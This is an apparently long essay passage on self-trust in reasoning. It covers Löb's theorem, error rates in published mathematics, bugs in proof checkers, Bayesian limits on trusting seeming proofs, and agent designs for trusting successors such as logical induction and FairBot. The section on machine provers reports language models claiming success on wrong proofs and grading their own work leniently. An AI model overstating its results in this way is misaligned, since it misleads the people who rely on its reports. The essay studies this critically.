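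Repetition can also reveal problems in the starting system. Halbach gives the example of a system with a new predicate P and the added axioms P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, plus "some number does not have P". These axioms are consistent with the system, because any proof uses only finitely many of them and the exception could always be a larger number. But every P(n) is provable, so uniform reflection implies that every number has P, which contradicts the last axiom. PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent" becomes inconsistent even sooner, as soon as its own consistency statement is added.

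Halbach's "overthinking objection" is that, if the thesis is correct, someone who accepts a reasonable system may be committed to accepting every statement. His two examples are not very worrying by themselves, since neither system is true of the ordinary numbers. The Friedman–Sheard theory of truth is a harder case. It proves no false statement of arithmetic, and logicians have taken it seriously as an account of truth, but adding uniform reflection makes it inconsistent. One can conclude either that nobody should accept this theory without reservation, or that a person may use a theory for some purposes without being committed to its soundness. The second conclusion seems reasonable for someone who uses the theory only to prove things about numbers.

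The step from PA to PA+1 becomes self-trust only if a person applies it to everything they accept, including the results of applying it. Suppose a mechanical list A contains all and only the mathematically certain statements, and someone is mathematically certain of this. By Brauer's argument, they can also be certain that A is consistent. A's consistency must then follow from A, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem unless A is inconsistent. Brauer concludes that nobody can be mathematically certain that such a list is complete. A person can be certain of everything on the list, and on each longer list that reflection produces, as long as they never assume that one of these lists contains everything they are entitled to be certain of.

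## How often accepted proofs are wrong, and how sure a proof should make one

Arguments for trusting PA assume that what looks like a PA proof is one. But mathematicians rarely write formal proofs. They write arguments in ordinary language that leave out many steps, and other mathematicians decide whether to believe them. Someone who relies on a theorem because it appeared in a journal therefore trusts those readers as well as the axioms.

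### Errors in published mathematics

Nobody has measured how often published proofs are wrong across the whole of mathematics. One of the few figures comes from a single careful reader, the algebraist George Bergman, who wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which assesses papers after publication. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through them for *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022) and judged that 28, a third, reported a serious error. A result was false in 11 of those papers, and in the other 17 the proof was wrong but the theorem may still be true.

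These two figures are easy to confuse. Lamport apologised in *Errors in Proofs* for once misdescribing the one-third figure; he should have said that the papers contained incorrect proofs or theorems.

The sample is small and not random. All the papers were in Bergman's field, ring theory. Lamport had to judge whether each mistake was a slip or something the author believed. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times, though he settled one borderline case so that the totals would match. Even if the 84 papers were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere between about 24% and 44%. Bergman may also have missed some errors.

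Counting published corrections is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. Lamport found only one earlier paper with relevant data. In it, Joseph Grcar counted the corrections that journals had printed, but he thought these revealed few of the errors.

A much larger survey is harder to interpret. Igor Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an automated referee to check tens of thousands of papers and reported errors in 3.6% of those in geometric topology, 11.4% in dynamical systems and 13.6% in the history of mathematics. He reports no systematic check of these verdicts by human mathematicians. The error rate for category theory is 6.1% in his table but 0% in his discussion of why the field is so reliable. He lists seven papers by Leonhard Euler as containing errors, but the verdict for four of them is "both wrong", which means the program's own attempt at the mathematics also failed.

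Lists of known errors do not show how often proofs are wrong, but they do show how long errors can last. *Proof errors*, by the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein, records that in 2002 Amnon Neeman published a counterexample to a theorem from 1961 that many people had used in the meantime. In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem that had appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* eight years earlier, and wrote that he did not know whether it was true. A 2004 paper claimed to prove the security of an encryption method that became an international standard, and in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found practical attacks on the method.

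*Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes significant mistakes by highly regarded mathematicians, some of which went unnoticed for many years, and includes several from Brent's own papers.

### Voevodsky's account of his own mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his errors in detail. One was in a paper he wrote in 1992 and 1993, on which he and his collaborators based much of their later work. He lectured on the paper in Princeton in 1999–2000, where Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as stated. He found a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for his purposes.

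The other error was in a paper Voevodsky published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to its main theorem but did not identify a mistake in the proof. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013. His online list of papers now carries a warning that the theorem is false, and he notes in *Publications* that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4".

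For fifteen years there was both an apparent proof of the theorem and an apparent refutation of it. Nobody took this to show that mathematics is inconsistent, because a mistake in one of the two papers was far more likely. The other errors described here are likewise evidence about how well people recognise proofs, and they give no reason to doubt the axioms.

Voevodsky blamed the way mathematicians check each other's work. Bernstein quotes him as saying that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". According to Nautilus, he estimated that each hour he spent on an idea required 19 hours of making sure it was right. As his work became more complicated, according to MacTutor, he wondered who would catch his mistakes, since even those in much simpler arguments took years to uncover. He decided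 that he needed a computer to catch them.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker, or proof assistant, is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. Most have a small core called the kernel, which accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the rules. The rest of the program helps people write proofs. Mistakes there should not let an invalid proof through, because the kernel still checks the result.

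In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof checker. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that the accompanying records list no use of "sorry", the command that makes Lean accept a step without a proof. But a successful check establishes only the formal statement, and only relative to the kernel, the definitions, the imported results and the axioms.

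The formal statement may not be the one people care about. Proofs in ordinary language can have a similar problem. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. Mathematicians judged 63 of its answers technically correct, but 50 of those solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification does not help with this.

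The kernel can also be wrong. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that the proof checker Isabelle/HOL accepted a pair of definitions that led to a contradiction:

1. Let T be a type whose members are the truth value "true" and the truth value of a statement c.
2. Let c be the statement "T has more than one member".

The type T contains only the values "true" and c, and c is defined to be true exactly when T has two members. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle tested definitions for circularity, but the test did not follow chains of definitions that passed through a type.

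A more mundane bug affected Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq. Its fast evaluation engine used too few bits to number the cases of a type. In a type with more than about 250 cases, two cases could get the same number, and Coq could prove a falsehood. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the theory behind Coq is very stable, but that people had found about one critical bug a year in the program.

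One response is to prove that the kernel is correct. Such a proof would also show that the kernel's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent checker cannot prove its own logic consistent. Each of the main attempts has therefore had to assume something stronger.

John Harrison, who created the checker HOL Light, verified a model of its 400-line kernel in 2006, using HOL Light itself. Ordinary HOL Light could prove that its logic is consistent when the axiom that there is an infinite set is removed from that logic. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom asserting that there is a much larger infinite set. This resembles the step from PA to PA+1, with a larger infinity in place of the soundness schema. Harrison left out the rules for definitions, which Ramana Kumar and colleagues later covered. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle,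 a version of HOL Light whose correctness proof extends down to machine code.

Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for most of Coq's logic and proved it correct in Coq, but they had to assume that computations in the logic always end. This assumption implies that Coq is consistent, because any proof of a contradiction would reduce to one in simplest form, and no contradiction has a proof in that form. If Coq is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove the assumption either.

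In 2019, Mario Carneiro proved on paper that Lean's logic is sound. He assumed the standard axioms of set theory and that, for every number n, there are at least n inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. The proof covers Lean's logic but not the program that checks proofs. In 2024, he presented Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean written in Lean, and reported the first steps towards verifying it.

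These results help someone who worries about bugs in the code, which, judging by the record, are probably the greater danger. They don't help someone who doubts the logic much, because that person has even more reason to doubt the assumptions. An easier precaution is to run the same proof through a second checker that other people wrote separately, though this helps only to the extent that the two checkers don't share mistakes.

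### Machine provers that grade themselves

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared human experts' verdicts on proofs written by AI language models with the models' own opinions of them. Eleven models wrote proofs in ordinary language for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models almost always claimed success, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. Three of the models then graded the answers out of 42, after they were given a correct solution and a marking scheme.

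| Model | Human graders' score for its proofs | Its own score for its proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 |

This was mostly general leniency, since o3-mini and Claude 3.7 graded other models about as generously as themselves. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found a problem more specific to self-assessment, as three of the four models it compared were least accurate when judging their own proofs. For example, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly and 85% to 88% of the other models'. Models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. But the best model, GPT-5, judged proofs correctly 89% of the time, close to the 90% rate at which two human graders agreed.

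Those models are now old, but newer ones also overlook their own mistakes. The system that Feng and colleagues tested included its own verifier, which passed 212 of its 700 answers. Mathematicians could classify 200 of these as right or wrong, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. In October 2026 Nie, Ye and colleagues reported in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that a separate verifier had found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Nie and colleagues also report that authors confirmed errors the verifier had found in their published papers.

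Detail is a poor guide to whether a proof is sound. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) published expert reports on 39 AI solutions to research problems. The referees repeatedly complained of solutions that treated routine steps meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones. The next round, in October, used a scoring scale from −1 to 1, so declining to answer could be better than submitting a bad proof. One system declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

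### Replacing the guarantee with a probability

Since accepted proofs are sometimes wrong, "if there seems to be a proof of A, then A is true" can't hold for every A. How much a seeming proof should raise one's confidence depends on what it is supposed to prove.

Suppose a seeming proof of a claim turns up with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.001 if it is false. It is 500 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true, so by Bayes' rule, finding one multiplies the odds on the claim by 500. A conjecture that started at even odds then has odds of 500 to 1, a probability of about 0.998.

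Now suppose the claim is "this atrocity is required", with a prior probability of one in a million. A seeming proof is just as strong evidence here, multiplying the odds by 500, but it raises the probability only to about 0.0005. The proof is still about 2,000 times as likely to be mistaken as to have a true conclusion.

Suppose next that someone independently checks the proof with a method that passes every sound proof and one in a thousand bad ones. If we assume for simplicity that any apparent proof of a true claim is sound, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by another 1,000.

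| Claim | Prior probability | After a seeming proof | After one independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conjecture | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.999998 |
| "This atrocity is required" | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |

So even after the proof passes an excellent check, the atrocity is probably not required. Passing a second check of the same quality would raise the probability that it is required to 0.998, but only if the two checks' errors were independent.

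Real checks of informal proofs are much weaker than this. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate, from how often their graders agreed, that each grader misjudged about 5% of the proofs. A pass from a grader who accepts one bad proof in twenty would raise the probability in the atrocity case from 0.0005 to only about 0.01. Nie and colleagues tested automatic verifiers that had to accept at least 95% of valid proofs. On research-level problems, the best verifier built on a deliberately weak model also accepted about 38% of invalid proofs, so a pass from it would multiply the odds by only about 2.5.

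The figure of 0.001 for false claims also depends on how hard people have looked for a proof. If a thousand people independently try to prove a false claim, and each has one chance in a thousand of producing a persuasive but mistaken proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the public sees only the persuasive proof, it is hardly evidence. A machine that can make thousands of attempts creates the same problem for its user.

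The same numbers illustrate Sorensen's junk knowledge. Before anyone has found a seeming proof, the material conditional "if I find a seeming proof of the atrocity, it is required" has a probability of about 0.999, because a seeming proof is unlikely to turn up. Once one does, the probability that the atrocity is required is still only 0.0005.

Löb's theorem does not rule out any of these estimates, because each leaves some chance that a proved statement is false. People designing artificial reasoners have studied the separate question of whether a formal system can consistently assign probabilities to its own conclusions.

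### Why checking the steps is not enough

The check in the example was supposed to catch every kind of bad proof. Checking the steps can't do this, because an argument with a false premise can still have valid steps. For example, "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is logically valid, even though its first premise is false.

Suppose, in the example, that half the seeming proofs of false claims contain a faulty step, and that the other half are valid but start from a false premise. Checking the steps removes nearly all of the first half and none of the second. For the atrocity, a pass now raises the probability from 0.0005 to about 0.001, not to a third. No number of perfect checks of the steps could raise it further, because valid arguments with false premises would pass them all.

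Mathematicians have this problem when they cite each other. In at least two of the papers Bergman reviewed, theorems were false because they relied on results from other papers in which he had also found errors. A proof checker can solve this by tracing every cited theorem back to the axioms. There are no agreed moral axioms to trace a moral argument back to, so someone who finds all its steps valid still has to ask whether its premises are more credible than the denial of its conclusion, as Moore did with Hume's argument.

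### Hume's doubts and the author's preface

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that the rules of mathematics are infallible but the people applying them are not, so people should treat what they prove as probable rather than certain. He observed that mathematicians grow more confident each time they check a proof, more so when their friends approve it, and most of all when the learned world applauds it. The chance of an error grows with the length of a proof. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 500-step proof has only about a 61% chance of being free of error.

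Hume then argued that after estimating how reliable our reasoning is, we should doubt the estimate, then doubt our assessment of that doubt, and so on. He thought each doubt would weaken the original belief until nothing remained of it.

Hume's conclusion that repeated doubts must destroy all confidence in a proof doesn't follow. Someone who puts a proof's chance of being right at 0.9, and then admits that the figure could as easily be 0.85 or 0.95, should still say 0.9. Even if every new doubt did reduce confidence, the reductions could get smaller. If the first doubt reduces confidence by 1%, the next by 0.01%, the next by 0.0001% and so on, confidence never falls below 98% of its starting level. Hume did not expect anyone to follow his argument to the end, because he thought that human nature makes people believe things whether or not they can answer the sceptic.

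His first point is sound, and it leads to the preface paradox, which D. C. Makinson published in 1965. An author has checked every statement in a long book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but the author's beliefs cannot all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the one in the preface is false.

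Probabilities remove the conflict. If the book has 300 theorems, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 5%. The author can be 99% confident of each theorem and about 95% confident that at least one is wrong. Confidence in each statement therefore doesn't always carry over to their combination. Proof in a formal system does carry over, because if PA proves two statements, it also proves the statement that joins them with "and".

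The author also differs from PA in expecting some of the book's theorems to be false. PA, if it is consistent, only fails to prove that all its theorems are true. A mathematician can leave open whether all of PA's theorems are true while expecting some of the theorems in their own collected papers to be false.

### Trusting one's future opinions

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should trust their own future opinions. He called his rule the reflection principle, though it is not one of the logicians' reflection principles. If P₀ is a person's probability now and P₁ their probability at some later time, the rule is:

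P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = r) = r

If I suppose that tomorrow I will be 90% sure of rain on Saturday, then on that supposition I should be 90% sure of it today. This rule is much closer to trusting whatever one concludes than to trusting a fixed method, because it applies however the later opinion was formed.

David Christensen illustrated this in 1991 with an imaginary drug that makes people confident they can fly. If I know that I have just taken it and that in an hour I will be 99% sure I can fly, then under the principle, I should be 99% sure already. William Talbott gave a counterexample without a drug the same year. I am certain that I had spaghetti for dinner tonight. A year from now I will have forgotten, and will probably give it only the probability that matches how often I eat spaghetti, but that is no reason to doubt it now.

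Van Fraassen supported the principle with an argument about betting. Suppose I now think there is a 1% chance that I can fly. A bookmaker pays me £1 for a ticket that obliges me to pay him £100 if I can fly. An hour later, when the drug has made me almost certain I can fly, he sells me the ticket back for £99. I have lost £98 whether or not I can fly. But Christensen pointed out that a bookmaker could also make a sure profit from a married couple who disagree, by buying from one and selling to the other. This doesn't show that the couple ought to have the same opinions. In the drug case, the sensible precaution is to have someone else hold my money.

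Van Fraassen defended the principle by comparing stating an opinion to making a promise. It would be odd to make a promise and add that one did not expect to keep it. The comparison captures part of what it means to stand behind a judgement, but people can make a promise and still arrange for someone to stop them if they change.

A restricted version of the principle avoids these counterexamples. If I am sure that I will form my later opinion by updating my current beliefs on accurate new evidence, using Bayes' rule and forgetting nothing, then I should defer to that opinion, because my later self will know everything I know now and more. Someone who expects a drug, a memory lapse or a manipulator to affect their later opinion cannot be sure of this.

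After finding a seeming proof, a person who meets the condition and starts with the example's probabilities would be about 0.05% sure that the atrocity was required. If they foresee being 99.8% sure after reading the same proof, with no further evidence, they foresee a mistake in their own reasoning and have no reason to adopt that opinion in advance.

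## Artificial reasoners designed to trust themselves or their successors

A program that rewrites its own code, or builds another program to replace it, must decide beforehand how far to trust the result. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff addressed this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which are agents that would approve of building agents much like themselves. They used the term "Löbian obstacle" for the difficulty that Löb's theorem poses for the most straightforward design.

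### Why each generation needs a weaker system

Suppose agent A has the goal of preventing a reactor from melting down, and acts only on proofs. It does b only if its formal system T proves "if I do b, there will be no meltdown". A could build agent B, which has the same goal and the same rule but more time to search for proofs. A can't predict what B will do, since otherwise it would hardly need B, so it has to reason about B in general:

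1. B's code lets it do b only if T proves "if B does b, there will be no meltdown".
2. So whatever B does, T proves that doing it prevents a meltdown.
3. What T proves is true.
4. So if A builds B, there will be no meltdown.

T can prove the first two lines from B's code. Line 3 is the soundness schema for T, and A needs an instance of it for every action B could take, including draining the coolant. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance about draining the coolant only if it also proves that draining the coolant prevents a meltdown. So if T is sound, A cannot justify building B. The same argument applies when B is A itself a day later, so A cannot justify relying on its own future decisions either.

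A can trust B if B uses a weaker system. If A uses PA+1 and B uses PA, line 3 follows from A's axioms. But B then has the original problem with its own successor. An agent that uses PA+3 can build one that uses PA+2, which can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses PA, and the sequence ends there. Starting with PA+ω only delays the end. PA+ω proves the soundness of each PA+n but not its own, so the first successor has to use PA+n for some particular n, and at most n more successors can follow. Higher ordinals don't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

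Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) calls this loss of mathematical strength undesirable. People usually imagine a self-improving program getting better at mathematics, but here it would lose the ability to prove some theorems with each improvement.

### Two partial remedies

One remedy in the 2013 paper is an endless chain of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which proves the soundness schema for the next. If every Tₙ is just PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, all the systems are inconsistent, by a variant of Löb's argument. The remedy instead gives Tₙ axioms stating that if n does not code a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. For any actual n, PA can prove the condition by calculation, so Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, and the line of agents can continue indefinitely.

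The chain is consistent if set theory is. Suppose set theory were inconsistent, with some number m coding a contradiction. Then Tₘ would add nothing to PA, Tₘ₋₁ would add only the claim that PA is sound, and so on back to T₀, so all these systems would be sound. Set theory can carry out this argument itself. If T₀ contained a contradiction, set theory could prove that it did, and could therefore prove its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules this out if set theory is consistent.

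The drawback is that every system Tₙ in the chain proves that set theory is inconsistent, because adding the assumption that it is consistent would bring back the unconditional chain and its contradiction.

This false belief can affect what the agents do. Suppose their goal is that someone eventually presses a button, and each agent leaves the job to its successor whenever it can prove that this will work. Agent n knows that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, and Tₙ proves that such proofs are correct. Agent n therefore leaves the job to its successor, as does every later agent, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this kind of failure the procrastination paradox. Each agent's proof relies on there being a later agent whose number codes a contradiction in set theory. That agent would have to press the button because it would have no grounds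 to trust a successor, but as far as anyone knows, no such number exists.

Benya Fallenstein devised another remedy, called parametric polymorphism. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified number, and for every formula φ the axiom:

**If κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).**

"This system" includes the new axioms, as in Self-PA, but here the resulting system is consistent. When κ is 0, the axioms are vacuously true. If they are true when κ is n, then all the theorems are true when κ is n, which is what the axioms mean when κ is n + 1. So the axioms are true for every value of κ.

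Suppose a new agent takes over the reactor each day, and each acts only on a proof that there will be no meltdown for the next κ days. Tomorrow's agent will have proved this for κ days from tomorrow. Today's agent can rely on that proof for only κ − 1 of those days, but if today is also safe, the total is κ days from today. So today's agent meets its own standard by building a successor with the same system and the same standard. Since the theorems hold for every value of κ, the reactor is safe for any number of days.

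The agent trusts only a slightly weakened version of what its successor proves. This works because one can state the goal with a time limit that shrinks by a day at each handover. If the goal is instead that a meltdown never happens, with no mention of κ, today's agent can rely on tomorrow's proof only by first proving that κ is greater than 0, which the system cannot do.

Both remedies also assume that agents can prove the consequences of their actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their approach only crudely to uncertain environments, and did not resolve how a self-modifying agent should decide when it has only probabilities.

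### Relying on a belief outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post by a newcomer to the problem, argues that artificial agents could trust their own reasoning as people do, without building chains of formal systems. The symbols of a logic L have no meaning until an agent connects them with things in its environment. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason flawlessly from those rules and still be wrong about the game. Whether L's theorems are true therefore depends on this connection, which L does not describe. The post proposes that the agent believe, outside L, that L's theorems are true. The agent would then trust the conclusion of another agent's proof in L for the same reason it trusts its own conclusions. The post claims that this "immediately dissolves" the obstacle.

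A commenter replied that L together with this belief is just a larger system, L′. An agent that reasons in L′ but explicitly endorses only L can trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, so it still can't trust itself.

The writer answered that B doesn't have to share the belief, but that both agents may hold it as long as they accept only proofs in L from each other. The commenter argued that this leaves two possibilities. If A must justify its own actions in L, it can't justify building B, because L does not prove its own soundness. If A may use L′ but B may not, B is a weaker reasoner than A, as in the original descending sequence. The commenter kept asking for an agent design that would behave differently from the one in the 2013 paper. The writer accepted that paper's mathematics but did not supply such a design.

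The commenter was right about successors. A could sensibly rely on proofs that B finds, much as a mathematician relies on a proof checker. But if B acts only on proofs in L, it can't build a similar agent C, because that would take a proof in L that C's proofs are true. The post's other, more promising suggestion is that the agent be less than certain of soundness, test that belief against the environment, and revise it when it fails. An agent could do that without contradiction, but the proposal needs an account of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to its own conclusions.

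### A system that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász offered such an account in 2013. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. By that theorem, arithmetic cannot define its own truth, but a language can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to that language's sentences.

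They started from any consistent theory and proved that some assignment of probabilities gives all its axioms probability 1, obeys the laws of probability and logic, and satisfies the following principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.**

So if the reasoner gives φ a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that its probability for φ is in that range. The principle also implies a kind of converse, that if the reasoner gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) is in that range.

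The test case is a sentence W that is equivalent to "W has a probability below 30%". If the reasoner gave W a probability of 20%, it would be certain that the probability was below 30%, and therefore certain of W, which contradicts the 20%. If it gave W 50%, it would be certain that W was false, which contradicts the 50%. This leaves 30%. The reasoner is then certain that its probability for W lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it can't tell whether the probability is below 30%, and gives that a 30% chance. If it knew the exact figure, it would know that W was false, which would contradict the 30%.

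This is knowledge of one's own opinions rather than trust in them, since a reasoner can know exactly how confident it is and still be badly calibrated.

The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it. Readers also found that the principle hardly constrains what a reasoner believes about choices it is sure it won't make, which are often the ones it needs to compare. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 10%", and suppose that an agent can take either £5 or a bet that pays £10 if G is false. The probability of G has to be 10%, so the bet is worth £9 on average. But the principle allows the agent to be certain that it will take the £5 and to believe that G would probably be true if it bet. It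 then values the bet at less than £5 and takes the £5.

A reader also noticed that the draft's main theorem, as written, covered only sentences that do not mention P, which made it trivial. Christiano replied that the statement was missing a prime symbol and that the proof established the stronger claim.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues presented a method that a computer can run, at least in principle, and that treats probabilities as market prices. Each day, a slow deductive process proves more theorems of a theory such as PA, and the reasoner sets a price between £0 and £1 for a ticket on each sentence. The ticket pays £1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

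Many desirable properties follow from this requirement. Suppose an efficient program generates a sequence of provable sentences whose proofs get longer and longer. If the inductor kept pricing these sentences well below £1, a trader could keep buying them and collect when the proofs arrived. The inductor therefore has to recognise the pattern and raise its prices before it sees the proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, compares this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

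The inductor comes to trust PA in a limited way. If PA proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency, the inductor's probability for "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But suppose PA is in fact consistent, and some computable rule sets a number of steps for each day. Then the inductor becomes nearly certain over time that no contradiction will turn up within that day's number of steps.

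It also comes to trust its own later opinions. A natural way to express this would be to replace "provable" in □φ → φ with "highly probable later":

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately

This resembles van Fraassen's principle, and a sentence like W refutes it. Let V be "my later probability for V will be below 80%". If the inductor learns that its later probability will be above 80%, it should conclude that V is false. The theorem avoids this by blurring the condition. Let I be a number that is 0 if the probability of φₙ on a later day f(n) is no more than pₙ, is 1 if that probability exceeds pₙ by at least a small margin δₙ, and rises in a straight line in between. The self-trust theorem is then:

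**Eₙ(1(φₙ) × I) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(I)**

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The symbol ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Efficient programs must be able to generate the sentences, the thresholds and the margins, and f(n) must be later than n and not too hard to compute.

Suppose pₙ is 0.9 and the inductor's expected value for I is 0.5. Late enough in the sequence, its expected value for 1(φₙ) × I is at least about 0.45. So, roughly, it gives φₙ at least a 90% chance in the cases where its later probability for φₙ will be above 90%. For V, the later probability ends up so close to 80% that I is almost 0, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0.

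This is real trust in conclusions that the inductor has yet to reach, and it doesn't lead to Löb's contradiction, because the inductor never asserts that everything it will believe is true. But the theorem describes only the long run and gives no useful bound on how long that is. It also requires very little when the inductor thinks it will almost certainly never become confident. If φₙ is a series of claims that various atrocities are required, and Eₙ(I) shrinks to 0, then both sides of the theorem's inequality shrink to 0, so the theorem holds whatever the inductor thinks about the remote case in which it is persuaded.

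The trust also extends only to later stages of the same algorithm, so the theorem does not show that an agent could rely on a successor with a different design. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* acknowledges that the algorithm is inefficient, does not make decisions, and may reason badly about things that logic rules out.

Like Christiano's result, this one holds for any consistent theory, true or false. An inductor based on PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" would become certain of that false axiom, and would trust its later opinions as much as an inductor based on PA alone trusts its own.

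### Two programs that wait for each other

An agent could try to avoid Löb's theorem by trusting only short proofs. For any particular limit, such as a million characters, PA proves "if C has a proof of at most a million characters, then C", because there are only finitely many such proofs and PA can check them all. But A would then have to examine every proof that B could possibly find, which defeats the purpose of building B. A general argument that covers every limit at once would be far shorter.

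Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that such an argument runs into a version of Löb's theorem. Let □ₘ mean "provable in at most m characters", let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

**If the system proves "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.**

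"Fast enough" means that f(k) grows faster than the length of proof needed to verify another proof of roughly log k characters. For a reasonably designed proof system, f(k) = k is easily fast enough.

Critch used the theorem to get two programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But in this version, each program can read the other's code before it chooses.

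A program called FairBot searches every proof of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if k is large. This is surprising because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both searches should fail. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

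Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot when the limit is k". The argument is Löb's, with attention to length:

1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot's search will find it, and FairBot will cooperate. So □ₖp(k) → p(k), and the system can prove this from the code.
2. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)", where "short" means much less than k characters.
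3. Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof. The system can verify that proof and combine it with line 2 to prove p(k). If k is large, all this fits into k characters.
4. By line 1, the FairBots then cooperate. So if ψ(k) has a short proof, p(k) holds, which is what ψ(k) asserts.
5. Lines 1 to 4 give one argument for all large k. Applying it to a particular k takes little more than writing k down, and even 10¹⁰⁰ has only 333 binary digits. So ψ(k) does have a short proof.
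6. Therefore p(k) holds.

FairBot can rely on hypothetical proofs of p(k) because its own code ensures that such a proof would make p(k) true, whereas a proof in PA that 2 + 2 = 5 would not make that true. FairBot resembles Smullyan's rheumatic reasoner, whose cure would work if he believed it would.

The same argument can also prove mutual defection. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than FairBot. If p(k) now means "this program defects against itself", line 1 still holds, and the rest of the reasoning is the same.

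FairBot has practical advantages. An earlier program cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so adding a harmless comment to one copy's code would make both defect. Critch proved that programs with different code can also cooperate, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and allows longer proof searches for opponents with longer code. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, if the proof system is sound. If the system were unsound, FairBot could find a proof that a defector would cooperate, then cooperate with it and lose. So FairBot's designer has to trust the proof system, although FairBot itself doesn't have to evaluate whether the system is sound.

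### The troll bridge

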